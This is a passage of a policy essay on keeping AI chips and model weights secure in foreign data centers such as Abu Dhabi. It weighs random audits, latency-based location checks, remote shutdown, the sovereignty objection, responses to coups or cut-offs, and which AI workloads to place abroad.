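A more unusual method would avoid sending inspectors. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A small sample could detect a large theft. If a tenth of the chips were missing, a sample of 29 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁹). If one in a hundred were missing, the sample would have to be about 300 for the same chance of detection.

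The burden on the owner would be light. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, and Avellar and Grunewald's figures imply about 160 a year in a fleet of 35,000. The newest Nvidia racks would make swaps more awkward, since technicians would have to pull out a tray of several chips. The method's best feature for dealing with political change is that the host has to respond quickly. A new government that stopped the chips at the gate would reveal its intentions within two days.

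### Location checks and their legal status

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round trip. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 6,500 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so an answer from there would take at least 65 milliseconds. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which makes it hard for another chip to impersonate it.

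Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They think it could be ready in about a year, whereas in 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. The method can't track chips that are switched off in a warehouse or in transit, and anyone who controls the network or a landmark could distort the result.

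Nvidia doesn't dispute the basic idea of tracking chips. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring tool that could show which country chips are in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone deploys it, when only deployment could provide that proof.

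No American law yet requires location checks. The Chip Security Act, which might require them, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July it was expected to go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

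The act may not produce location checks even if it passes. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" and let it choose among several, including periodic audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't have to mean unannounced, so an owner could fix or hide problems before the auditors came. The duty applies when a chip is exported or transferred, so it may not cover chips already installed in Abu Dhabi.

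The bigger limitation here is that location checks, which detect smuggling, would miss a government's seizure of a data center because the chips would not move. They would also miss the host selling a Chinese company access over the internet. *5G CATS* makes the related criticism that current location schemes only report where a chip is and leave the response to the exporter, a regulator or an inspector.

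### Remote shutdown

"Remote shutdown" can mean three things. A developer can withdraw its own model by canceling accounts, refusing keys and deleting files. A cloud company can shut down machines it manages from another country. Both methods exist, and they need a working connection and administrators who still have access. The third is a chip that stops working on an outside authority's command or when a permission expires. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no such "kill switch" and should not have one.

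One proposed design would put up to 10,000 tiny security blocks on a chip, each of which would stop after a fixed amount of computation until it received a new license. Ansari says the blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design would route all traffic to the chip through a single guarded processor. A cheaper option would adapt the counters that chips already use to measure performance, but these were designed to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

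An expiring allowance is the only control discussed here that would stop seized chips even if they had no network connection. Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with it would take another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034, by which time the owners will probably have replaced the first chips in Abu Dhabi.

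Congress hasn't decided whether to require controls that can stop chips from working. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* discusses a draft Chip Security Act that avoids mandatory kill switches and bars any feature that could disable a chip without due process. Representative Bill Foster wants to go further and intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips. Reuters reported on an earlier plan of his to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

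### The sovereignty objection

Host governments have good reasons to reject a shutdown switch held in Washington. Abu Dhabi plans to run government offices and its state oil company on the machines it would control. The US government could shut them down during an unrelated dispute, and American policy can change as easily as the host's. Anyone who hacked the switch could also use it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and to act on it. A host with a foreign switch in its data center would have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty.

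Supporters can reply that the host already depends on American suppliers for new chips and software, and that a shutdown under published rules would be more predictable than an export ban that Washington can impose overnight. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concedes that whoever runs the landmark servers for a location-locked chip could disable the chip by refusing to answer it. As technical remedies, it suggests making the chips' messages anonymous, so that a server can't single one out, and letting chips trust servers run by several states. Ansari argues for a lower standard, under which hardware would have to reveal tampering but not prevent it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

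These answers would protect the host from abuse but weaken the shutdown when it matters most. If messages were anonymous, a server could not single out a site that rebels had just captured. If the host's own servers counted, its new rulers could approve their own chips. A switch that a host can accept would therefore do little after a coup. Governments might compromise by requiring several named states to agree before a shutdown, but nobody has built such a system.

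A host has a much weaker objection when a developer withdraws its own model, because the host keeps its chips and can run something else. Withdrawal can still be disruptive, as Europeans feared when the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost his email, so a host might reasonably ask for notice. But notice is dangerous for the developer because it gives someone time to copy the weights.

### Four situations

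The table below assumes that an American company operates the site, a host-state company owns the chips, and an American developer keeps the encryption keys in the United States. Its entries are judgments based on who controls what, because no frontier site has yet been through any of the scenarios except normal operation.

| Situation | Controls that hold after a day | After a month | After a year |
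|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly succession | All seven | All seven | All seven, but new managers at the host-state company may loosen vetting and reporting |
| Host demands joint control | All seven | All seven, while visas and inspections become bargaining tools | Supply and location checks. Encryption and remote withdrawal hold only if the developer still has sole control of the keys. The host shares control of the rest |
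| Armed takeover | Supply, and encryption of stored weights. Remote withdrawal works until somebody cuts the network | Supply. Encryption probably holds for weights that were not in use | Supply of new chips. Encryption is doubtful |
| Cut-off by the exporting government | All except normal supply, which Washington has stopped | Encryption and remote withdrawal, if the host hasn't taken over. Inspections and American staff may be gone | Encryption at best. The threat to stop supply has no force left |

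An orderly succession is the safest kind of political change because the people who run the site keep their jobs. Any trouble would most likely be gradual. If a new ruler of Abu Dhabi replaced G42's chairman, the next chairman might bring in staff the Americans had not vetted, or lose interest in voluntary reporting.

A demand for joint control is the situation most likely to produce an unsupervised site. A host could ask for its own administrators, a share of the keys, or access for a ministry as a user. American export rules might not prevent the last of these. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that, under the July 2026 rule, the UAE's exemption covers chips whose recipients and users are all on an approved list. The list includes government agencies, and the exemption applies whoever leads the UAE. BIS could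 amend the list, but it would first have to notice the problem and be willing to confront the UAE over it. The developer is better placed than BIS to refuse joint control, because it can make sole control of the keys a condition of having its model there.

In an armed takeover, the first few hours matter most. The chips are probably lost, and the developer has to delete the weights while its administrators can still log in. Someone must have the authority to give that order at night and on uncertain news, knowing that a false alarm will cut off paying customers. The CIA had drums for destroying documents at Behshahr but did not use them, which suggests how easily a prepared measure can go unused. An automatic rule, such as deleting the weights if the site misses several scheduled confirmations, would be more reliable, but in a region where drone strikes have already interrupted service, it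 would sometimes trigger by mistake.

A year later, the new rulers would own a working data center but have no suppliers, and the lack of new chips would hurt them more than the lack of spare parts.

A cut-off by Washington is different because the exporting government sets the timing and can damage its own side's controls. Ordering American companies to stop work would also remove their administrators, their vetted staff and their ability to monitor users. The host would have less reason to respect the remaining controls, just as Russia kept foreign aircraft after sanctions ended their leases. Washington risks only the chips if developers delete their model weights before the announcement, but if officials announce first and give companies a month to wind down, the host can spend that month copying whatever it can reach.

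### What to place abroad

A developer can't count on any of these controls in a takeover, but it can decide beforehand what to keep at the site. Brookings also frames the policy question as which workloads belong in which countries, and plans to publish a framework by about May 2027.

| Work placed abroad | What a copy would give away | What the developer loses if the site goes | Cost of stopping there |
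|---|---|---|---|
| Training the newest models | An unreleased model, with training methods and data | Months of work that are hard to move | None |
| Serving the newest models | The best released model | Capacity, which it can replace if it has spare chips elsewhere | Training must find power at home |
| Serving less capable models | A model that rivals may soon match | The same | Customers abroad get the best models over long-distance links or not at all |
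| Serving open models only | Nothing secret | The same | The developer earns little from the site |

Keeping only inference abroad protects training methods and unfinished models, but the finished model's weights would still be on site. Brookings would also treat inference for research as sensitive because developers use it to build new models, so a rule that allowed inference without specifying its users would miss some of the risk. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* rates inference as easier to move than training, with medium rather than low portability.

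Serving only less capable models abroad does more to limit the harm from copied weights. An old model loses value as better ones appear, so a developer could send each model abroad some months after releasing it at home. Most customers who want the newest model can tolerate using it from a distant data center. This is harder for a government that insists on keeping its data in the country, as Abu Dhabi does for some of its work.

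None of these choices reduces the number of chips that a new ruler could seize, which only sending fewer chips would do. The same machines that serve a modest model to developers can run an open model for the new ruler, and can train one if the network between them is fast enough.

The restrictions can also make a deal less durable, because a host that gets only old models and a small share of the compute has less to lose by breaking it. In the earlier worked example, cooperation was worth $1.5 billion a year to the host, and a secure ruler had no reason to seize the chips. If restrictions cut that to $0.8 billion, future cooperation would be worth $7.2 billion to the same ruler, less than the $8 billion from seizing the chips a year after they arrive. A developer that withholds its best models can offset this by sending chips in smaller batches, so that the host never has a full new fleet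 to seize.
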